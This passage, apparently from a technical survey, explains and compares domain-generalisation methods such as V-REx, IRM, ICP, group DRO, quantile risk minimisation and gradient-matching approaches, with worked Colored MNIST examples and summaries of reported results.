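The weights in MM-REx jump whenever a different environment becomes the worst. Variance REx (V-REx) avoids this by adding a smooth penalty to the sum of the risks:

R_V-REx(θ) = Σ R_e(θ) + β Var(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ)).

Var is the average squared distance of the risks from their mean R̄, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0 and environments of equal size, V-REx is ordinary training. As β goes to infinity, V-REx forces the risks to be equal, as MM-REx does.

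The gradient shows what the penalty does during training. The derivative of the variance with respect to R_e is (2/m)(R_e − R̄), so each environment's gradient enters the update with the weight

w_e = 1 + (2β/m)(R_e − R̄).

These weights always add up to m. An environment's weight is negative when its risk is more than m/(2β) below the mean. With risks of 0.2 and 0.6 and β = 10, the mean is 0.4, and the weights are 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1 and 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. The update then pushes the first risk up and the second one down. Once the risks reach 0.38 and 0.42, the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, and training pushes both risks down. MM-REx with λ_min = −1 would keep its weights at −1 and 2 however small the gap. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and more effective in practice, and think its smoother gradients may be why.

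With two environments, the methods differ only in that MM-REx penalises the gap between the risks in proportion to its size, while V-REx penalises it in proportion to its square.

A small variance also limits the worst training risk, because

max R_e ≤ R̄ + √((m − 1) Var).

To see why, let d be the worst risk minus the mean. Deviations from the mean sum to zero, so the other m − 1 deviations must sum to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal −d/(m − 1), so the squares of all m deviations sum to at least d² + d²/(m − 1) = d²m/(m − 1). This sum equals m Var, so d² is at most (m − 1) Var. With two environments, the bound is exact. For risks of 0.2 and 0.6, it gives 0.4 + √0.04 = 0.6.

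Wang and colleagues use this bound to justify ProME, which adds the variance penalty and an IRM penalty to the average risk over two inferred environments. The bound covers only those environments, so to extend it to the real groups, they add a term Bρ, where B is the largest possible loss and ρ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far any real group is from the inferred environment most like it. They do not estimate ρ, but on Waterbirds it must be about 0.98 or more, because ProME splits the training images into two halves of about 2,400, and the smallest group, with 56 images, makes up at most 2.3% of either half. The term therefore adds about 98 percentage points or more to the bound on the error rate, which then guarantees almost nothing.

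### Colored MNIST by hand

The table compares two Colored MNIST models under each objective, one that classifies by colour and one that classifies by shape. It uses error rates as risks, and the model with the lower value is better under that objective.

| Quantity | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Error, training environment 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Error, training environment 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Mean risk | 0.15 | 0.25 |
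| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| MM-REx, λ_min = −1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| V-REx, β = 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Group DRO keeps colour, since even its worse error of 0.20 beats 0.25. For MM-REx the colour model scores 0.2 − 0.1λ_min, which exceeds 0.25 once λ_min falls below −0.5. At that point the extrapolated environment is one where colour disagrees with the label in 25% of images and is no better than shape. For V-REx the variance of the colour model's risks is 0.05² = 0.0025. Its objective is 0.3 + 0.0025β, compared with 0.5 for shape, so V-REx prefers shape once β exceeds 80. (If the objective uses the mean of the risks instead of their sum, as some papers write it, the threshold is 40.)

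These thresholds assume that the model follows either colour or shape. Suppose it can follow colour on a random share a of the images and shape on the rest. The V-REx objective becomes 0.5 − 0.2a + 0.0025βa², and the best share is a = 40/β for any β above 40. At β = 80 the model still follows colour half the time, and at β = 1,000 it does so 4% of the time. Under MM-REx, the best share falls straight from 1 to 0 at λ_min = −0.5. V-REx needs a very large β to remove the last of the dependence on colour because its squared penalty is very small when the gap between the training risks is small.

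Trained networks behave similarly, although they minimise a smooth loss. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, raising β brought the risks in different Colored MNIST environments closer together. The larger of the two training risks was lowest at β = 100, so group DRO would have stopped there. Larger values of β raised the training risks but made the network rely on shape.

### When equal risks recover the causes

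Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about when REx recovers the causal relation between X and Y. In both, a predictor satisfies REx if it has exactly the same risk in every environment and no other such predictor has a lower risk. Both also assume that X includes all the direct causes of Y, that the environments differ only by interventions on X, and that Y is equally hard to predict at every input. The last assumption matters because if the noise in Y differs between environments, the causal predictor has unequal risks and does not satisfy REx.

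Theorem 1 assumes that each variable, including Y, is a linear function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise, and that the loss is the squared error. It also assumes that the training environments include three for each input, in which interventions fix that input at three different values, so 10 inputs require 30 environments. Under these assumptions, a linear predictor that satisfies REx has exactly the coefficients of the causal equation for Y.

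The three-variable model with X1 → Y → X2 shows how the proof works. Take a predictor aX1 + bX2, and let an intervention fix X2 at the value x. The risk is

(1 − a)²σ₁² + σ_Y² + b²x²,

where σ₁² is the variance of X1 and σ_Y² that of the noise in Y. If b is not zero, this is a quadratic function of x, and a quadratic takes any given value at most twice. Fixing X2 at 1 and at −1 gives equal risks whatever b is, but a third value breaks the tie unless b = 0. Fixing X1 at three values then forces a = 1 in the same way. With more variables, the proof finds the last one in the causal order whose coefficient is wrong and derives the same contradiction.

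This proof uses only the equality of the risks. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, need fewer environments because they also require the common risk to be as low as possible. In the example, with X2 fixed at any value other than zero, the risk cannot fall below σ_Y², and it reaches σ_Y² only if a = 1 and b = 0. A baseline environment and one intervention per input are therefore enough. They also show that only the effects of Y need interventions if the other inputs vary enough to separate their influences. Their version requires only the equation for Y to be linear, and the noise need not be normally distributed.

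Theorem 2 does not assume linearity, but it requires far more environments, one for every possible intervention on X. The loss must also be a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. The log loss used to train most classifiers is one example. Under these conditions, a predictor that satisfies REx matches the probabilities produced by the causal mechanism of Y at every input x.

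The proof has two steps. First, the causal mechanism has the same risk in every environment, because Y always depends on its causes in the same way and is equally hard to predict at every input. Second, any other predictor differs from the mechanism at some input x. One environment contains only x, and there the other predictor has a higher risk than the mechanism. If its risks are equal across environments, they are all higher than the mechanism's, so it does not satisfy REx.

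Nobody can collect infinitely many environments, so Krueger and colleagues offer Theorem 2 as an insight into the principle. Having all the environments would not help ordinary training in the same way, because the model would still learn to rely on colour if nearly all the data came from the two Colored MNIST training environments.

### The reported gains

Krueger and colleagues tested REx on Colored MNIST with the network and settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM, replacing only the penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

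| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

The three methods with a penalty perform very differently from the two without one, which agrees with the calculation above. The differences among the penalties are too small to rank them. Krueger and colleagues also note that they tuned the settings on the test set. The results therefore show that suitable settings exist, but a developer without test data might not find them.

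Eastwood and colleagues later ran the comparison with a different network set-up and five penalty strengths. V-REx reached 71.6% and IRM 69.7%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on greyscale digits. These results depended on a period of ordinary training before the penalty took effect. Without it, V-REx reached only 55.2%.

The claim that REx copes better than IRM with covariate shift rests on three altered versions of Colored MNIST. As in the original, the link between colour and label differs between the training environments. In addition, the environments differ in one of the following:

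- the balance between the digits 0–4 and 5–9
- how often the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 appear, with 0 and 5 removed
- which of two shades of red and two shades of green appear

The parameter p sets the strength of the added shift, and at p = 0 the training environments share no inputs. V-REx was significantly more accurate than IRM on all three versions.

To check that IRM had not simply been given poor settings, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings for each value of p, with penalty weights from 100 to 1,000,000. When the shift was strong, IRM never beat chance. V-REx beat chance in 4.4% of trials with unbalanced classes and 23.7% with unbalanced digits, both at p = 0.1, and in 2.0% with unbalanced shades at p = 0.2. This is evidence that the REx penalty can work where the IRM penalty does not. However, 2.0% of 340 is only about seven combinations, and a trial needed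 just over 50% accuracy to count, while a model that uses shape can reach 75%. At high values of p, REx succeeded less often than IRM. It also more often produced degenerate rules such as "the opposite of colour", which do badly in training and well in the test environment.

The last gains come from simulated robots in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The program observes the robot's state with added noise. Krueger and colleagues appended a noise-free copy of one or two of the state variables, multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the test environment. Within any one environment, the copy predicts future rewards better than the noisy observations do, but its scale changes between environments. Unlike with Colored MNIST, they chose the penalty settings on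 a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart. They then ran two other tasks ten times each, one with a walking robot and one with a finger that spins an object. REx earned more reward than IRM and ERM on both. The setup suits REx unusually well, because a multiplier of 3 continues the step from 1 to 2.

REx's advantage was much smaller on data that Krueger and colleagues had not constructed to test the method. They used 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise in the following year, treating each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. Averaged over 20 ways of dividing the years, accuracy was 55.5% for REx, 55.3% for IRM and 54.6% for ERM, and the differences were not statistically significant. V-REx also performed about as well as ERM on DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks.

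### How strong should the penalty be?

The theory provides little guidance on which β to use. The hand calculation gives 80 for Colored MNIST only because it assumes the stable feature is already known, and that value is meaningless for other datasets. Two later methods replace β with a quantity that is easier to interpret.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, penalise the standard deviation instead of the variance:

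R_RVP(θ) = R̄(θ) + λ · SD(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ)).

The change ties the penalty to a perturbation set. If an adversary can move the environment weights up to a distance r from equal weights of 1/m, keeping their sum at 1, the worst-case risk is exactly the mean risk plus r√m standard deviations, so λ = r√m. With three environments, this adversary's possible weights form a disc, whereas those in MM-REx form a triangle. Xie and colleagues describe risk variance penalisation (RVP) as equivalent to MM-REx, but the strength λ at which the two agree generally depends on the model's risks. With two environments, they agree for every model when λ = 1 − 2λ_min.

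Xie and colleagues propose setting λ = 1.96/√m, where m is the number of training environments, which gives 1.13 for three environments. If the training environments are random draws from all possible environments, their mean risk is an uncertain estimate of the true average. With this λ, the objective is an upper bound on that average with a probability of about 97.5%. The argument relies on an approximation for large m and assumes the model is fixed in advance, although training chooses the model by minimising this same objective.

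A bound on the average risk also does not fit the purpose, because it does not limit the risk after an extreme shift. In Colored MNIST, with m = 2, the rule gives λ = 1.39. The colour model then scores 0.15 + 1.39 × 0.05 = 0.22, below the shape model's 0.25, so RVP selects the colour model. It would select the shape model only if λ were above 2.

On PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, the rule's λ did about as well as other small values. Xie and colleagues held out each style in turn, tracked accuracy on whichever style the model did worst on, and recorded the highest value it reached during training. Averaged over the four held-out styles, this accuracy was 87.0% with λ = 1.13, 86.7% for group DRO and 86.2% for ERM, but the standard deviation between runs was as high as 3.3 points for a single style. With λ = 100, the average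 fell to 83.5%.

A further experiment by Xie and colleagues shows why the training risks have to be low as well as equal. They trained networks on Colored MNIST to hold both risks at a chosen level without trying to reduce it. The networks ignored shape, and their accuracy was almost the same as on data where the labels were random with respect to shape. At one stage of training they predicted the label associated with the colour, and at a later stage they predicted the opposite label.

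Quantile risk minimisation, the method of Eastwood and colleagues, also treats environments as random draws, but it targets the risk in a single new environment instead of the average. The developer chooses a probability α, and training minimises the level that the risk in a new environment will stay below with that probability. If α = 0.9, the model's risk should stay below this level in nine new environments out of ten. To estimate the level, the algorithm fits a smooth curve to the training risks. The curve extends past the largest of them, which lets the method extrapolate to higher risks than those seen in training. As α approaches 1, the method forces the training risks to be equal.

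If the curve is a normal distribution, the objective is

R̄ + z_α · s,

where s is the sample standard deviation of the risks and z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution, for example 1.96 for α = 0.975. The sample variance s² divides by m − 1 instead of m, so it is m/(m − 1) times Var. Setting the objective equal to the V-REx objective divided by m then gives β = m² z_α/((m − 1)s). (Eastwood and colleagues give m z_α/s, because they use s² in the V-REx penalty as well. Matching the gradients instead of the objectives halves either value.) For risks of 0.2 and 0.6, s is 0.28, and α = 0.975 corresponds to a β of about 28. Once the gap has narrowed from 0.4 to 0.04, the same α corresponds to a β of about 277. A fixed β therefore stands for less and less caution as the risks converge, which helps to explain why useful values are hard to guess in advance.

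The method works best with many environments. On iWildCam, the wildlife-camera dataset in WILDS, Eastwood and colleagues trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. With α = 0.9, the average test loss was 0.98, compared with 1.31 for ERM, and 90% of the test cameras had a loss below 1.81, compared with 2.73 for ERM. Group DRO did worse than ERM on both measures (1.73 and 3.36). On a dataset of molecules with 44,930 training environments, ERM had the lowest average loss by a small margin (0.051, against 0.053 with α = 0.99), but its worst loss was more than twice as high (16.04 against 7.16).

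With few environments, α can't be read as a real probability. In Colored MNIST, the whole curve is fitted to just two risks. For the colour model they are 0.1 and 0.2, so the mean is 0.15 and s is 0.07, and the method prefers shape once α exceeds about 0.92. But the colour model's error in the test environment is 0.9, more than ten standard deviations above the mean. Under the fitted curve, such an environment would almost never occur. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that α approximates a real probability only if training and test environments are independent draws from the same source, which they say is rarely true in practice. They suggest collecting data with this in mind, for example by training a system on 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying it nationwide.

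## Seeking features whose best classifier is the same everywhere

REx compares environments by the model's average loss in each. Two earlier methods compare them in more detail. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) compares the whole distribution of the model's errors, and IRM compares which classifier would be best in each environment. The choice of comparison matters most when some environments are noisier than others.

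### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, designed ICP to find the causes of a variable Y, not to predict well in new environments. They assume that the environments differ by interventions on variables other than Y. Y then depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, and the residuals, the errors left after predicting Y from those causes, have the same distribution in every environment. ICP searches for sets of variables with this property:

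1. For each subset of the inputs, regress Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the residuals are the same in all environments, and discard the subset if they are not.
3. Report the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the variables ICP reports are all true causes with probability at least 95%. This holds because the true set of causes passes its own test with that probability, and when it does, any variable found in every passing subset must belong to it. The method is conservative and reports no variables if the environments are all alike, because the empty subset then passes.

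Peters and colleagues applied ICP to gene-knockout data. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout experiments than in the ordinary observations. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so YPL273W alone is a plausible set of causes.

The number of subsets doubles with every additional input. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have about 10^236. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the number of causes, or first discarding inputs that don't help predict Y. Arjovsky and colleagues point out a more basic problem with images. ICP assumes that the inputs are meaningful causal variables, and pixels are not. A cow can appear anywhere in a picture, so no fixed set of pixels causes the label "cow". The same is true of words at fixed positions in a text.

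A fast search that always works is unlikely to exist. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether two environments share any non-trivial invariant solution is NP-hard, even for linear relations. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data, but that no efficient algorithm can solve if a standard kind of hardness assumption holds. Both results show that hard cases exist, but practical cases may not be among them.

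### From a two-level problem to a gradient penalty

IRM learns its features instead of choosing among given variables. It splits the model into features Φ and a classifier w that uses them, and solves

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every e, no other classifier has a lower risk R_e on the features Φ.

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own optimisation problem. With squared error or log loss, the constraints require the average of Y for a given feature value to be the same in every environment where that value occurs.

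In Colored MNIST, colour is 80% reliable in one training environment and 90% reliable in the other. The best classifier based on colour gives log-odds of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in the first and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. The best classifier based on shape gives log-odds of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both environments.

Solving the two-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty on how far w is from being the best classifier in each environment. The gradient of the risk with respect to w works better as a penalty than the more obvious squared distance between w and the best classifier. Suppose the features in the three-variable example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, are X1 and cX2. As c shrinks, the best classifier needs a larger weight on cX2, and this weight reaches about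 91 in the first environment at c = 0.01. The squared distance therefore grows as the features approach the invariant solution, then drops suddenly to zero at c = 0. The gradient, which is zero when w is the best classifier, changes smoothly with c.

A model could still cheat by shrinking its features and enlarging w to match, which leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the gradient smaller. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w. They prove that in the linear case w can simply be the number 1, so that the model's output f_θ serves as the only feature. This gives the practical version, IRMv1:

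R_IRMv1(θ) = Σ [R_e(θ) + λ (∂R_e(w·f_θ)/∂w at w = 1)²].

The dummy scale w never changes during training. The derivative of the risk in environment e with respect to w shows whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower that risk. If a model is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another, neither derivative is zero, so the penalty is positive.

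IRMv1 checks only this rescaling, whereas IRM compares w with every possible classifier. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this difference can make IRMv1 generalise worse than ERM.

### The three-variable example in numbers

The two training environments in this example differ only in σ², the variance of the noise in X1 and Y. The table gives the best linear predictor of Y from each set of inputs, fitted separately in each environment, along with its risk, measured as mean squared error.

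| Inputs | Coefficients, σ² = 10 | Coefficients, σ² = 20 | Risk, σ² = 10 | Risk, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on X1 keeps its coefficient, but it has by far the highest risk. ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments gives X1 a weight of 0.06 and X2 a weight of 0.94. Changing the balance between the environments hardly helps, because the weight on X2 always stays between 0.91 and 0.95. Group DRO also fails, because its solution corresponds to some weighted average of the training risks. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this remains true when a fixed baseline is subtracted from each risk.

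The IRMv1 penalty can be worked out by hand. For the predictor aX1 + bX2, the derivative with respect to the dummy scale is

2σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + 2b².

This can be zero for both values of σ² only if the bracket and b² are both zero. So b must be 0, and a must be 0 or 1. If a is 0, the model predicts zero everywhere and has risks of 20 and 40, twice those when a is 1, so IRM selects X1 with a coefficient of 1.

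With a finite penalty, the result is only approximate. At λ = 10,000, the best predictor still gives X2 a weight of about 0.12, and at λ = 1,000,000, about 0.03. The penalty is very weak near the invariant solution because, once a has adjusted, it grows only with the fourth power of b. V-REx has a similar weakness in Colored MNIST.

REx fails completely here. The risk of aX1 + bX2 is

σ²[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²,

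which is the same in both environments only if a = 0 and b = 1. That predictor simply copies X2, and its risk is exactly 1 in each. Making the risks equal therefore selects the effect and discards the cause. The REx theorems exclude this case by assuming that Y is equally hard to predict everywhere.

ICP rejects every subset of the inputs. With X1 alone, the residuals have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With no inputs, the variance of Y itself changes from 20 to 40. In the remaining regressions, the coefficients change between environments.

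Arjovsky and colleagues also simulated a larger version with ten causes and ten effects. Some of its eight settings added hidden common causes, and some mixed the inputs so that no single input was purely a cause or an effect. IRMv1 recovered the true weights most accurately in all eight, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's, while ICP tended to reject true causes. When Krueger and colleagues tried REx on these tasks, it handled hidden causes and mixed inputs but performed poorly when the noise in Y varied between environments.

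The number of environments that IRM needs is less clear. For linear models with d inputs and features of rank r (roughly, r independent features), Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments carries over to all environments if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments. With 20 inputs, that means more than 12 environments for rank 10 and more than 39 for rank 1. The condition is not always necessary, since two environments are enough in the three-variable example, where it would require more than three. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear features.

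### What each method holds equal

| Method | Equal across training environments | Choice in the three-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| ICP | Coefficients and distribution of residuals | No subset passes |
| IRM | Best classifier on the features | X1, coefficient 1 |
| V-REx with very large β | Average loss | X2, coefficient 1 |

IRM tolerates the change in noise because, with squared error, the best classifier depends only on the average of Y for each feature value, not on the spread around it. Krueger and colleagues therefore expect IRM to do better than REx when some environments are inherently noisier than others.

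This advantage is smaller in classification. When labels are 0 or 1, the average label is the probability of a 1, so changing the noise also changes the best classifier. If 25% of Colored MNIST's labels were flipped in one environment and 10% in the other, a classifier based on shape should be 75% confident in the first and 90% confident in the second, so IRM would reject shape as well as colour. IRM still tolerates noise that depends on the input. For example, if blurred digits have noisier labels and are more common in one environment, the correct probability for each image is the same in both environments even though the risks differ.

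Under pure covariate shift, REx has the advantage over IRM instead. P(Y given X) is the same everywhere, so a model flexible enough to represent it can satisfy the IRM constraint while using the full input. IRM therefore doesn't force the model to discard any features, and it offers no advantage over ERM. REx can still change the solution by moving capacity towards inputs that the model handles badly, as in the COSTLY and CHEAP example.

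Covariate shift can also stop IRM from detecting a spurious feature, because IRM compares environments only at feature values that they share. Take the version of Colored MNIST with two shades of each colour, and suppose each training environment has its own shades. A network that uses only colour can predict labels with 80% confidence for the first environment's shades and 90% for the second's. Its confidence then matches its accuracy in both environments, so the IRM penalty is zero. Its error rates still differ, at 20% and 10%, and V-REx penalises that difference. This probably explains much of V-REx's advantage over IRM on that dataset.

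### Matching gradients and curvature

IRMv1 pushes one derivative towards zero in every environment, while other methods compare the derivatives of the risks between environments. The simplest reason to compare them is that a training step that lowers the risk in one environment also changes the risk in others. If G_1 and G_2 are the gradients of two environments' risks, a small gradient descent step of size η on the first risk changes the second by about −η G_1·G_2. The step therefore lowers both risks when the inner product is positive, but raises the second when it is negative.

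*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) introduces Fish, which rewards large inner products between the gradients of different environments. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes two related methods, AND-mask and Fishr. AND-mask sets a component of an environment's gradient to zero if its sign differs from that in most other environments. Fishr makes the variance of individual examples' gradients within each environment similar across environments.

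The evidence on whether Fish aligns gradients is mixed. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* reports that on an artificial dataset and five from WILDS, gradients from different environments agreed more at the end of training under Fish than under ERM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that on Colored MNIST and PACS, the angles between Fish's update and the environments' gradients fluctuated considerably, and that those gradients were less correlated under Fish than under ERM.

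Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, bring these methods and IRM into one account. They hold the features fixed and consider only the last layer, with parameters θ. Their bound limits how much worse a classifier can do in a new environment than in training, after subtracting the lowest risk achievable in each. Suppose one classifier θ* is best in every training environment, as IRM requires. All the gradients are then zero at θ*, and the risk of a nearby classifier θ* + t is approximately

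R_e(θ*) + ½ tᵀH_e t,

where the Hessian H_e is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the risk curves. If the Hessians are equal, the same small error in the classifier costs the same in every environment. The bound is accordingly ½δ times the largest difference between two Hessians, plus smaller terms, where δ limits the squared distance from θ*.

If no classifier is best everywhere, the bound also includes differences between environments in their gradients and in how far each one's risk is above its own minimum. IRMv1 reduces the size of the gradients, Fish and AND-mask reduce the differences between them, and Fishr approximately matches the Hessians across environments. The bound does not include the plain differences in risk that V-REx penalises. Unavoidable noise in an environment raises both its risk and its minimum, and the bound subtracts the minimum.

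Hessian matching can fail in the same way as invariant representations, when a useful feature's distribution differs between environments. In the three-variable example with X1 as the only feature, the second derivative of the risk is 2σ², which is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. A Hessian penalty therefore discourages the use of X1, although its coefficient never changes. Chen and colleagues note that matching derivatives of the last layer amounts to matching moments of the features, such as their variances and covariances.

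Chen and colleagues' own method, Closed-Form Moment Alignment (CMA), penalises differences in both gradients and Hessians, using exact formulas for the last layer. They first tested it on fixed features, processed so that one classifier should be best in every environment. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | Fishr | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
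| CelebA | 72.2 | 69.6 | 74.2 |
| MultiNLI | 68.8 | 71.6 | 69.7 |

Chen and colleagues then trained whole networks on five DomainBed datasets. Average accuracy was 71.5% for CMA, 71.2% for Fishr and 69.2% for ERM. About two thirds of CMA's gain over ERM came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.5%. They chose the settings using held-out data from the test environment. They present these results as support for the theory rather than as a claim that CMA is the best method.

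Like group DRO, the theory also assumes that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. No such mixture can produce the reversed colours in the Colored MNIST test set, so the bound does not explain the largest gain. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution, but the mixtures in their theorem can contain only the training environments, and there are usually few of those.

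### Invariance as a criterion of truth

David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, later made a broader case for invariance in *Against All Likelihood* (2026), which criticises the standard practice of training language models to maximise the likelihood of their training text. Likelihood is not necessary for truth, since improbable things happen every day, and it is not sufficient either. If a training corpus repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model trained on it will meet its training objective by repeating the claim. People would believe such a claim only if they also met it in newspapers and encyclopedias and heard it from teachers and friends. They should treat a claim as an error or propaganda if it appears in the largest source but all the others contradict it.

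In the three-variable example too, the spurious relation predicts Y better than the true one, and more data from the same environments would not change that.

The argument depends on which sources or environments one compares. Lopez-Paz takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that stays the same under all "admissible transformations". Lopez-Paz acknowledges that nobody can list these transformations in advance. According to Nozick, scientists discover them together with the facts. This describes science reasonably well, but it gives little help to a developer with data from five hospitals. If all five use the same misleading marker on their scans, the marker's relation to the diagnosis is invariant in training.

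Lopez-Paz also concedes that the evidence that IRM is better than ERM "was limited", and suggests two reasons. A label carries only a few bits of information, too little to show which mechanism a model has learned. The two-level problem is also hard to solve, so researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1. Lopez-Paz hopes that the longer outputs of language models will reveal more about how they reach their answers. These explanations are plausible, but they support the goal of invariance rather than the IRM penalty as a way to reach it.

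The main objection Lopez-Paz considers is that scale could make explicit invariance unnecessary. With enough data, the training set would include every correlation under every condition, and a model would learn which ones hold through ordinary training. Lopez-Paz replies that new environments keep appearing, so a deployed model always works partly outside its training distribution.

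## The case for ordinary training on pooled data

Scale is not the only argument for ERM, which also requires no environment labels or choice of penalty strength and doesn't give up accuracy in familiar environments to equalise risks. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that on most problems ERM was more accurate in new environments than methods designed to handle them. Those methods lost less accuracy between old and new environments, but they were less accurate in the old ones to begin with.

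### Many environments drawn at random

One argument for pooling is that spurious patterns cancel out. If some hospitals mark the scans of their sickest patients and others mark the scans of their healthiest, the mark predicts little in the pooled data.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a guarantee of this kind. They assume that the training and test environments are independent random draws from one population, and that the goal is low average risk over that population. The environments may otherwise differ in any way. ERM's average risk then exceeds the lowest achievable by at most a term that depends on the model's flexibility, plus a sampling term proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of training environments. At 90% confidence, the sampling term falls to 0.1 at about 740 environments. With five hospitals it is 1.2, so the bound is uninformative because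 an error rate can't exceed 1.

Such bounds are usually loose, but Wang, Wu and Zhang prove that any learning algorithm needs a minimum number of training environments. They attribute weak benchmark results to having too few.

Li and colleagues add that a method claimed to beat ERM must either learn from fewer environments or make assumptions about how environments arise. REx makes such assumptions. They recommend ERM with stronger regularisation than familiar environments would require, because a model can overfit to its training environments as well as to its training examples.

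Pooling also works with very few examples per environment. If every example came from a different random environment, the pool would be an ordinary sample from the average distribution, and standard learning theory would apply. Group DRO and REx need enough examples from each environment to estimate its risk.

Zheng (2026) argues in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* that ERM also needs a minimum number of samples per environment. The number needed falls as environments are added, but only down to a fixed floor. With the paper's illustrative constants and a target of 0.1, the formula gives 971 samples for one environment, 142 each for ten, and never fewer than 50. However, the proof wrongly assumes that one model fitted to the pool has a training loss no higher than separate models fitted to each environment. Separate models fit the training data at least as well.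 Suppose half the environments label everything 0, the other half label everything 1, and the only available rules are "always 0" and "always 1". Either rule is wrong on half the pool, yet the bound on its excess loss shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The floor is therefore unproven. When one rule is best everywhere, the guarantee from Li and colleagues needs only one example per environment, provided there are enough environments.

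A low average risk can hide complete failure in some environments. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of environments and only errors in the rest. They ask how many random environments a learner needs to stay below a target error in nearly all new ones, assuming that some available model stays below it in every environment.

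Their answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is defined for a target error, such as 30%, and a margin α. The models shatter a set of environments if, for every way of dividing the set into two parts, some model has an error more than α below the target in every environment in the first part and above the target in every environment in the second. A model's success in some of these environments then doesn't indicate how well it will do in the others. The dimension d is the size of the largest set that the models can shatter. If the only models are the colour and shape rules for Colored MNIST, d is at most 1, because shattering two environments takes four models.

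With m training environments, the share of new environments in which the learner misses the target is at most of order d(log m)²/m. Dwork and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better than d/m in general, so keeping this share below 5% can take on the order of 20d environments. The dimension d is 1 if all the environments are sufficiently similar. It is at most about log(1/α) times the VC dimension, a standard measure of a model class's flexibility, but for large networks this bound is too large to be useful in practice.

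This result supports group DRO more than ERM because it applies to the model with the lowest worst-case training error. Dwork and colleagues show that pooling can fail in the same setting. If one model has 30% error in every environment and another has 0% in half of them and 50% in the rest, ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

Colored MNIST can be extended to show when cancellation works. Suppose environments are drawn at random, and colour disagrees with the label in 10% of images in nine out of ten environments, but in 90% of images in the rest, which are reversed. If the only options are to classify by colour or by shape, group DRO switches to shape once the training data include one reversed environment, and 29 draws include at least one with a probability of 95%. ERM keeps colour even with unlimited environments, because colour is wrong in 18% of the pooled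 images and shape in 25%. It would switch only if reversed environments made up more than about 19% of the population. Whether keeping colour is a mistake depends on the goal, since colour is more accurate on average but wrong in 90% of images in reversed environments.

The variance of the risks connects the two goals. Li and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the risk is at most three standard deviations above the average in at least nine environments out of ten. If the risks were equal across the whole population, a guarantee on the average would cover every environment. This gives some support to V-REx, but Li and colleagues warn that reducing the variance across the training environments doesn't necessarily reduce it across the population.

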